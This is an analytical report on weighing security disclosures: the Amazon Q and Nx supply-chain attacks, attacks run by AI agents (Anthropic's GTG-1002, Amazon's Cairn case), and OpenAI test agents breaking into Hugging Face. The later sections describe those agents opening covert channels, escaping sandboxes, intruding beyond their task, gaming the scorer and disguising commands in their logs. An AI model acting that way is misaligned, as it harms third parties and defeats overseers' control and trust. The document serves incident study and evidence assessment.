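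Amazon called its documents security bulletins and never presented them as the full post-mortem its critics wanted. The bulletins do not fully answer any of the questions Bargury asked in The Stack: when the attacker had taken the tokens, how far the tokens' permissions reached, how long Amazon's repositories had been vulnerable to this attack, what Amazon had asked GitHub to delete, and which searches had uncovered the theft.

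Amazon's description of its fix was also too optimistic. Amazon had added protection against reading tokens from memory, but in August 2025 Wiz took a token from a process the protection didn't cover. With that token, Wiz gained control of the repository for one of Amazon's most widely used software libraries. Wiz reported this privately, and Amazon extended the protection.

### Reading "no impact" and "no evidence"

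A vendor can conclude that there was "no customer impact" by examining the malicious code, by searching logs, or by noticing that no customer has complained. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations about their leaked Nx data, most said they hadn't known that the attack affected them.

What the vendor counts as impact also matters. An Amazon spokesperson said that "no customer resources were impacted", which could be true even if many customers had run an attacker's code. The first bulletin made the much broader claim that the issue hadn't affected end users. In the ordinary sense of those words, that was wrong, because users had received malicious software that they needed to remove.

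Amazon's statement about the flaw that Wiz found was better because it told outsiders where Amazon had looked, though they still can't see the logs. Amazon said it had audited the logs of all its public build repositories and the related CloudTrail logs, which record activity in Amazon's cloud, and had found that nobody else had used the flaw. The Nx team was also careful about the other secrets stored in its repository. It said it had "not found any further malicious activity at this time" and was still checking.

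Vendors have most reason to understate how many people an attack reached, how long it lasted, how early they knew and how much they contributed to it. They also have reason to separate the attack from their paid products. Strumpflohner states that Nx Cloud, the company's hosted service, "was not affected by this incident at any point", but doesn't say how the company checked. He also writes that "our publishing process itself wasn't breached". This is narrowly true, since the attacker published from outside the usual process, but the attacker got the token by running the company's publishing workflow with a modified script.

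A vendor's statements are more credible when they embarrass the vendor. The Nx team said it saw a public warning and then failed to fix the problem completely, and Amazon said its token had inappropriate permissions. Neither had an obvious reason to invent these failures.

### Checks the vendor does not control

Public code repositories and package registries let outsiders check parts of a vendor's account. Bargury found the release dates for Amazon Q in GitHub's public records and recovered a deleted complaint by lkmanka58 from GH Archive, an independent collection of public GitHub events. The archive was important because Amazon appeared to be removing traces of the attacker's activity from GitHub, according to The Stack.

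Outside records can also confirm what a vendor says. Nx reported that GitHub began hiding the leaked repositories at 5:05 AM Eastern time on 27 August, and Wiz's *s1ngularity* gives 9 AM UTC, five minutes earlier. GitGuardian dated the first leaked secret to 00:32:48 that day. If that time is in Central European Summer Time, the leak happened in the same minute as the first malicious release in the Nx timeline.

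The malicious versions of Nx on the npm registry lacked provenance, a signed statement of where a package was built, which recent genuine versions carried. The Nx team worked out from this that these packages hadn't come from its normal release system. But npm installs packages without provenance, so its absence didn't stop anyone from installing the malicious versions.

The person who makes a commit can set its stated author and date, so these are weaker evidence than GitHub's own record of when an event happened. Bargury noticed that the Amazon Q downloader commit had the same message and author date as an earlier, harmless commit by someone else, perhaps to make it look routine. Zenity Labs' copy of his article, *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, mentions only the matching message.

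Registries may also remove the evidence to protect users. Snyk's *Embeded Malicious Code Affecting nx package* notes that the malicious versions and their contents are gone from npm, so later researchers need a saved copy. Public databases still list the packages. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* has entries for them dated 27 August, and the entry that GCVE reproduces for one package names the same two versions as the Nx advisory. However, that entry cites the advisory as a reference, so the match isn't fully independent confirmation. A second advisory appeared on 25 September, but CIRCL's *GHSA-8mjq-32x3-22qf* (2025) shows that it was withdrawn as a duplicate, so anyone who counts both will count the same attack twice.

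The hacker claimed to have opened the first Amazon Q pull request in late June from "a random account". Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month and found none. That doesn't disprove the claim, because the hacker may have used a different account. The pull request that exposed the token is still missing from the public evidence, so outsiders can rely only on what Amazon and the hacker have said about how the attack began.

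## Two threat reports on attacks run by AI agents: Anthropic in 2025, Amazon in 2026

Outsiders could check the vendors' accounts of the Amazon Q and Nx incidents against public code repositories. When attackers use AI agents, the best evidence is usually private, either in the records of the company that runs the model or on the attackers' own server. In November 2025 Anthropic reported such a campaign based on its own records. A year later Amazon reported another, based on a server that the attacker had left open. Both companies said that agents did most of the work, and both linked the attacks to China. Outsiders could confirm much more of Amazon's account because the agents had used a flaw in software that anyone can download.

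### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

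In Anthropic's account, the campaign worked like this:

1. People chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
2. They built a framework around Claude Code that split the attack into small tasks and connected the model to hacking tools, most of them open source.
3. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive tests.
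4. Claude scanned the targets, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.
5. People reviewed the results at a few points, for instance before Claude moved from scanning to exploitation.

Anthropic said that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude performed 80–90% of the campaign, according to its blog post, or 80–90% of "tactical operations", according to the full report. These differ because the campaign includes choosing the targets and building the framework, which are hardly tactical operations. Anthropic also put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. Neither document explains how Anthropic counted.

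Anthropic also admits in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic had little reason to make this up about its own product, so the admission adds some credibility to the report. But it also means that a transcript in which Claude announces a break-in doesn't prove there was one. To confirm a break-in, Anthropic would have needed a victim's confirmation or the raw output of a command. It wrote that it had validated a handful of intrusions but didn't explain how.

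### What the critics objected to

Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, victims' names or logs. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont took the lack of indicators as a sign that Anthropic didn't want others to check its account. He also thought the report gave defenders almost nothing to do, because existing detection systems should already recognise open-source hacking tools.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the claim of autonomy. He told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, when ordinary users got refusals and nonsense. Daniel Card, another security professional, called Anthropic's report marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models.

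Card's and LeCun's objections were about motive, but a company can have a motive to publish something true. Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because Anthropic could have published indicators, such as the attackers' addresses, without naming any victim. If a company had found one of those addresses in its logs, that would have confirmed a real attack, but not whether Claude or a person had entered the commands.

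Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave a few more details in interviews. He told the Wall Street Journal that as many as four of the attacks had succeeded, and he said the operators' part was to send short messages telling Claude to continue or asking whether it was sure. These details made the claims more specific, but they also came from Anthropic and gave outsiders nothing new to test.

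Anthropic corrected one error within a day. Its blog post had said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second", which was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. On 14 November Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, and added a note describing the change. The mistake doesn't affect the rest of the account, but it shows that nobody had carefully checked a striking number before publication. The dated note is better practice than Amazon's unannounced rewriting of its Amazon Q bulletin, because it lets readers see which articles relied on the old text.

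### Amazon finds an open control panel

Amazon published its report on 20 November 2026 under the name of CJ Moses, a chief information security officer at the company. Its evidence came from Cairn, an open-source framework that runs AI agents as automated penetration testers. *US tells agencies to patch a flaw hackers’ AI agents found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 10 September Amazon found an attacker's Cairn server on the internet that required no login. Anyone who came across it could read the full history of prompts and output.

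The attacker had given the agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities outside mainland China and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning access to a command line on the target machine. The campaign began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours, and much of it failed. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the agents spent about 16 hours on a Redis database at one university. They tried to load unauthorised code, escape the database's restrictions and corrupt its memory, and then attacked other services nearby. In another operation, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, and none worked.

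They succeeded against MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The attack had four steps:

1. The agents identified the software and mapped its API, the set of functions that other programs can call.
2. They found an upload function that didn't check file names properly. A name containing directions to another folder made the server save the file there, a type of flaw called path traversal.
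3. They used it to write files outside the folder meant for uploads.
4. In a later session, they wrote code into a file that Python runs whenever it starts. They then called a training function that started Python, and the code connected back to the attacker as root, the account with full control of the machine.

The 11 minutes in the headlines cover only the time from mapping the API to writing files. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that root access came later. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* includes root access in the 11 minutes in its headline, though its article describes the separate session in which the agents gained it. The figure also leaves out more than 22 hours of failed work on the other two targets. It fairly measures how quickly the agents exploited one badly protected program, but not how long they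 took to break into a university.

The human operator then stepped in for one session, gave the agents a tunnel into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon thinks the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network but hasn't confirmed it. IBTimes UK also misses that there were two universities, because it describes the tunnel as leading into the network the agents had already entered.

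### What others could confirm

MONAI Label's maintainers confirmed the flaw after Amazon reported it. On 19 October they merged a fix that keeps uploads inside the approved folders and rejects file names that are empty or begin with a dot. Anyone can install the old version 0.8.5 and test it for the flaw. The entry *monailabel* in the catalogue of Pentest-Tools, a security-testing service, lists an automated scanner check for it. This evidence establishes the flaw independently of Amazon.

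Like Ray, MONAI Label ran without a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server could exploit it. Its maintainers also tell users to keep it off untrusted networks, but unlike Anyscale, they didn't dispute the report. MONAI Label was supposed to keep uploads in one folder and failed to, whereas Ray ran submitted code as intended.

The CVE record, CVE-2026-133968, appeared on the same day as Amazon's report and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. At that time the maintainers' advisory still showed no CVE number. The Hacker News attributes the missing number to a delay in updating the page, so the record and the advisory should be counted as one flaw.

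CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The alert, reposted in NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*, cites "evidence of active exploitation". Research and proofs of concept don't qualify, so the listing supports the claim that someone used the flaw in a real attack. But this support may not be independent. The listing came three days after Amazon's report, and the alert doesn't identify the evidence, so CISA may have relied on Amazon's findings. The listing also doesn't show that an AI agent was involved, because CISA would have used the same words for an attack carried out entirely by hand.

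| Claim | Support from parties other than Amazon | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| MONAI Label had the flaw | The maintainers' confirmation and fix, the CVE record, tests on the old version | Established |
| Attackers used it | The KEV entry, possibly based on Amazon's evidence | Established |
| They got root access to a university server | None public, though the method fits the confirmed flaw | Likely, on Amazon's word |
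| They used it at a second university | None | Amazon's inference |
| The agents chose the methods themselves | None for this attack | Rests on Amazon |
| Writing files took about 11 minutes | None | Rests on Amazon |
| The attacker has links to China | None | Amazon's judgement, with moderate confidence |

The table has no row for stolen data because Amazon reported no theft of images or patient data, according to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026). The article also notes that the company didn't name the universities. Root access would have let the attackers copy anything on the server, but nobody has shown that they did, or that the server held real patients' scans.

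### Whether a fixed version existed

Press reports disagreed about whether a fix was available. On 21 November The Hacker News wrote that users had no fixed version to install, and Infobae repeated this a day later. IBTimes UK wrote that the developers had released a security fix. *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), a Japanese article published by Mynavi News on 25 November, resolves the disagreement by reporting that the maintainers released version 0.8.6 on 22 November UTC.

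| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October | The maintainers merge the fix into the source code |
| 18 November | They publish the advisory, which lists no fixed version |
| 20 November | Amazon's report and the CVE record appear |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6 |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |

The Hacker News and Mynavi News were both right when they published. IBTimes UK's sentence was true of the source code, whether or not its writer knew of version 0.8.6. The earliest article was the most careful, but it is now the one to avoid copying because its advice for users with no fixed version is out of date.

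The fix was in public source code for 34 days before users could install it as a release. During that time, an attacker who read the change could have worked out the flaw, while most administrators had not been told to act. Later attacks on MONAI Label would therefore be weak evidence that other attackers' agents had found the flaw on their own.

### Measuring the agents' share

Amazon describes in words how the work was divided, which is more useful here than Anthropic's percentage because it shows which decisions a person made. The operator supplied the targets and the goal. The agents then adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step", as Moses puts it, until the session with the tunnel.

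The evidence is also good because prompts and run histories show directly what a person asked for and what the agents did. In the ShadowRay attacks, by contrast, Oligo had only the style of the code to suggest that a model wrote it. Amazon's decoy servers are another source of such direct evidence. According to the summaries of Moses's reports on the AWS Security Blog, agents running on ARTEX, a similar framework, sent these servers requests in October and early November 2026. The requests contained the agents' own working memory from attack campaigns.

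Without such records, a company has to be more cautious. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals had planned to use on a large scale. Google said that AI was likely involved and that it did not believe its own model, Gemini, had been used. Google could check only the second point in its own records.

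An agent's actions are hard to count even with full records. Amazon reported 148 steps against the Redis database, but Mynavi News calls them 148 *series* of operations, so a single step may contain many commands. Their average rate of one every six and a half minutes may therefore not be comparable with the several requests per second that Anthropic reported. The 30,000 password attempts are weak evidence of AI involvement, since an ordinary script can make them. The agents' search for usernames in directories and papers is better evidence of autonomy, though it would add very little to a count of commands.

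A case from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, shows how easily readers can credit an AI with a person's work. Unit 42 described an attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly by running the Chinese model DeepSeek through a framework called Hermes Agent. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* quotes the results that Unit 42 confirmed for the manual and AI-run work combined: data stolen from three Citrix NetScaler systems and commands executed on 11 Marimo notebooks. But The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) lists the Citrix and Marimo attacks among the attacker's manual operations, so the confirmed successes seem to be the person's. DeepSeek did narrow down the targets and try to exploit three vulnerable systems.

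The same Hacker News article attributes the exploitation of an Apache Tomcat flaw to an "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign", but two paragraphs later counts that flaw among the manual operations. Unit 42 also said that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. The hundreds of hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

In the MONAI Label case, the claim that the agents found a new flaw needs evidence that the flaw wasn't already public and that the operator didn't hint at it. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* reports that Amazon judged with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because Amazon found no earlier fix, advisory or mention in vulnerability databases. The agents are therefore unlikely to have looked the flaw up, but someone, including the operator, could have known of it privately. Only the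 prompts can show whether the operator gave a hint, and Amazon is the party that has reported what they contained.

Readers also can't tell from the name Cairn which language model the attacker used, because a framework of this kind coordinates agents and sends their requests to a model. If it was a commercial model, the company that runs it may have its own copy of the prompts and could confirm Amazon's account. There is no such second record if the attacker ran an open model on a private machine.

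### What later attacks add to Anthropic's account

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report Cairn in real attacks, according to Help Net Security. The other accounts are at least as serious:

- Gambit Security examined an attacker's server and described a campaign against online shops that used Cairn and two other frameworks. The attackers compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 unexpired card records.
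- NorForge found more than 20 open Cairn panels and tied them to three groups that wanted money. The largest group had run more than 1,100 attack projects.
- Palo Alto Networks counted 25 autonomous operations against at least 19 organisations and said that at least ten of these were compromised, as UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes* relays from Ars Technica. In one case the agents altered a voting document on industry standards.

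Together, these reports largely resolve Tentler's general doubt. By late 2026 several attackers had got AI agents to do long stretches of hacking, and some of the records came from the attackers' own servers rather than from a company that sells the model. The reports are weaker evidence of what Claude Code could do in September 2025, a year earlier and with different tools. They also concern other campaigns, so they can't confirm the 80–90% figure, the 30 targets or the link to the Chinese state.

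Readers can reasonably accept as established Anthropic's claim that attackers used Claude in hacking attempts against real organisations. Anthropic could see its own accounts, and none of the critics offered evidence that the activity hadn't happened. The 80–90% share isn't established, because nobody can say what it means without a method of counting. The successful intrusions are plausible, and Anthropic says it validated them, but its report cites no victim or log to support them.

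### From Chinese prompts to a Chinese state

Amazon gave three grounds for its "Chinese-nexus" label: the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the attacker used China Standard Time, and the universities could plausibly interest China. It didn't connect the attacker to a known group or establish that a government was involved. Moderate confidence seems about right for this evidence. An attacker could fake both the language and the time zone, but this one left the control panel without a password, so they probably weren't planting false clues with great care.

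The other Cairn cases make the use of Chinese weaker evidence of state involvement. NorForge's largest group also spoke Chinese, and it wanted money. Chinese prompts on a Cairn server are therefore consistent with crime as well as espionage, so the argument for espionage depends mostly on the choice of universities as targets.

Secondary reports changed the details of even this limited evidence. The Hacker News described the time zone clue as a setting, IANS as a feature of the scripts, and UA.News as a configuration of the model itself. The model's configuration would be odd evidence, since the model may belong to a company with no part in the attack. Infobae's full headline says that Amazon attributed the attack to China, but its article correctly says that Amazon did not link it to any government.

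Anthropic claimed high confidence in state sponsorship, a stronger attribution than Amazon's, but published none of the links to servers, accounts or earlier attacks that would let others judge it. It may well have had them. Anthropic's "high confidence" and Amazon's "moderate confidence" aren't on a common scale, but Amazon's more cautious label is better supported because readers can see the reasons for it.

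### When the only witness also gains

Anthropic had the GTG-1002 records because the attackers were using its service. A rival security firm could not get customers' conversations with Claude, so Anthropic was the main source, and perhaps the only one, for what the AI did.

Anthropic also sells AI. In its report, it argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it important for defence, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. A frightening account of a capable model can therefore work as an advertisement, even though it also tells customers that criminals misused the product. Admitting the misuse was against Anthropic's interest, but once it had done so, attributing more of the attack to Claude made the model look more capable.

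Amazon's position is similar, though its own model wasn't said to be involved. Mynavi News reports that the company used the case to recommend automatic responses to attacks, with people supervising the results. Amazon sells such defences, and Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* describes how the company uses information from its decoy servers in its paid security products. This commercial interest is a reason to scrutinise the claims that make automation seem urgent, especially the 11-minute figure, but it doesn't cast doubt on the flaw, which the maintainers confirmed.

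Outsiders also had a better chance of seeing Amazon's evidence than Anthropic's. The Cairn server was open to the whole internet in September, so another firm that scans for such servers may have saved a copy. NorForge found more than 20 open panels, which shows that other people were looking. If one of them has the same run history, it could still provide independent support for the claims about autonomy and speed.

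Companies do have to protect victims, and a log full of university addresses and working passwords can't simply go online. Even small details can identify someone, since only a few universities in a region may run MONAI Label. But a company could publish a good deal without that risk:

- **The attacker's traces.** Server addresses and file hashes belong to the attacker, so other organisations could search for them without learning who the known victims are.
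- **The prompts.** With names and addresses removed, the operator's instructions would show whether anyone had hinted at the flaw or chosen a method.
- **A timed extract.** For the 11 minutes, Amazon would only need to show the tool calls between the first request to the API and the first file written. The flaw now has a fix, so this would give attackers little they couldn't learn from the source code.
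- **The method of counting.** Anthropic could state what it counted as one operation, how many there were and how many a person had started. That would take a paragraph and expose nobody.

For anything more sensitive, the company could let outside investigators read the complete records under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own conclusions. Victims could also confirm a break-in through a national response team without being named publicly. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not the company selling the product.

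## Intrusions by AI developers' own agents: Hugging Face and the cases disclosed late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers read many of the agents' actions, messages and recorded reasoning, the kind of evidence that had stayed private in the GTG-1002 case. Hugging Face and OpenAI also published their own accounts, which makes this the best-documented intrusion by AI agents so far. Three other cases, at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, became public weeks or months after they happened, with much less evidence.

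### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company said an autonomous agent system had got into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data.

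At this stage, Hugging Face had only inferred from the pattern of actions in its logs that AI had done the work, and it did not know which language model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open model without any. Both suggestions were wrong, because the models belonged to a developer that had deliberately loosened their restrictions for a test.

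The size of the attack was also uncertain. In the same post, Hugging Face reported both "tens of thousands of automated actions" and more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions in its logs, which is closer to the lower figure.

OpenAI did not yet know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation,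 Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

This is very good evidence of who was responsible, because the two companies collected the traces separately, before either knew of the connection, and the conclusion went against OpenAI's interests. It is much stronger than the evidence linking the MONAI Label attacker to China.

OpenAI (2026) announced the finding on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face had itself detected and stopped the attack, and OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack ended. OpenAI's statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" could be misread as saying that OpenAI caught the attack. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is also slightly wrong, because OpenAI had named a combination of models, as the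 article reports.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

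Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. In outline, the intrusion went like this:

1. On 8 July agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and a route to the internet.
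2. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them.
3. On 11 July agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.
4. Over the next two days they extended their access, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories.
5. On 13 July Hugging Face cut them off.

The agents also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged it, so the company's early statement that its published software was clean still stands. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later statement that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. OpenAI adds that its agents copied some private evaluation data into public datasets on the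 platform, which the word "accessed" does not convey.

The whole effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without solving the task. They didn't rely on this method because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that.

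### Three accounts compared

The outside researchers came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Each of the three accounts rests on different evidence:

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of about 17,600 actions on its own systems | Who ran the agents, until OpenAI got in touch |
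| OpenAI | Its own systems, the agents' runs, and files they had stored outside | Hugging Face's servers, except through the agents' records and what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs | Hugging Face's systems, and any OpenAI records that OpenAI did not hand over |

They agree on most of the important points:

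| Question | What the accounts give | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents were they? | OpenAI's, running GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | Yes |
| What was their task? | ExploitGym | Yes |
| When did they attack? | Mainly 11–13 July, though Hugging Face's count of actions starts on 9 July | Nearly |
| How large was the attack? | Hugging Face: about 17,600 actions. OpenAI: commands run on 41 server workers. METR and Redwood: about 700 agents | Different units, so no conflict |
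| Why did they do it? | Hugging Face and OpenAI: to get test solutions. METR and Redwood: mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Only in part |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the source for the numbers of agents, where an agent is one run of a model on one task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The 700 were runs of the same two models, and about 95% of them used the internal one. Hugging Face could see only what reached its servers, and in its account of 27 July it still wrote about a single agent.

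The same investigation found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. This is consistent with the figure for the group of 1,200, which covers slightly more than five days and probably includes many agents whose runs didn't overlap with the attack. The 90% figure is the better measure of how readily an agent joined when it had the chance.

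The accounts differ more seriously over motive, meaning here the aim that appears in the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as writing that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI had given the same explanation a week earlier, but it also contributed to Hugging Face's account, so these are not two independent findings.

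Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so a solution would have been little use to them. OpenAI's August summary gives both explanations. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they expected the scorer to reject it.

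The second explanation is probably more accurate, because Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' messages and reasoning. The files the agents opened can't settle the question, since records of earlier test runs might contain solutions as well as clues about scoring. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same aim. An author who needs a short phrase can safely write that the agents were trying to cheat the test.

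### How independent the investigators were

OpenAI gave Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood access at its premises. They had planned to stay two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. The investigators said OpenAI spoke openly with them. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

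The later visits improved the evidence a good deal. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

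OpenAI still set important limits:

- **Period.** OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter post with the same title, gives the period as 7–13 July, which is when nearly all the transcripts date from.
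- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.
- **Access.** The team couldn't run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to ask for data.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information. The team's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one.

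The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A public accident investigator with legal powers to demand records wouldn't have this concern, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

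A less obvious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the transcript analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that nobody caught for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The team says it can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose.

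The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents had developed a way to make one command look like another in the record, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands disguised this way. All the ones the team found were small, obvious tests. Even so, investigators of an AI attack can't assume that the attacker hasn't tampered with its own log.

It would be wrong to say that independent experts confirmed OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues investigated how the agents behaved, using records that OpenAI supplied. They didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and readers have only OpenAI's description of what it validated.

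### What an author could have written at each date

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Articles from those weeks weren't careless just because they lacked facts that came out in August. They should be judged by the evidence available when they appeared:

| Date (2026) | New document | A sentence the evidence supported |
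|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | "Hugging Face says that AI agents broke into part of its systems. It does not know who ran them." |
| 21 July | OpenAI's announcement | "OpenAI says that its own models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test." |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's update | "Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on other services." |
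| 26 August | The reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood | "About 700 agents took part, according to METR and Redwood, and the agents were trying to cheat the test." |

Blaming criminals on 17 July was a guess. By 21 July both companies supported the first three claims about the case: that flaws existed, that agents used them, and that the agents were OpenAI's. The agents got online through a flaw in outside software, JFrog's package service Artifactory, and there is separate support for that flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes in which JFrog lists eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. These CVEs concern JFrog's product, not the break-in at Hugging Face.

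Some early wording also needed correction. On 21 July OpenAI called its second model "pre-release", which suggested a product about to launch. A week later it said the model was an internal prototype and "was never intended for public release". The Hacker News, reporting that update, mistakenly wrote that the prototype "was meant for public release".

OpenAI's assurance about its upcoming models also covered only the Hugging Face intrusion. It said on 28 July that no model planned for release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". In August it disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its next product, Astra, had taken part in a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but shortening the first to "no upcoming models were involved" might have misled readers about the 19 July break-in.

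Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also edited its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), replacing firmer language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. The softer wording fits what Wijk and colleagues found a month after the first version. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates them, and Anthropic's note on its corrected request rate is a good example.

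The August reports revealed the most about OpenAI, which had not mentioned any warning signs in July. It now disclosed that a team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. The responders closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.

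Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this fairly. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone write that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May", and mention that an internal team had noticed. The distinction between the company and the team matters because OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. Nobody outside the company has checked this. OpenAI's admission that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response is credible because it embarrasses the company, but its claim about who didn't know is more convenient and deserves more caution.

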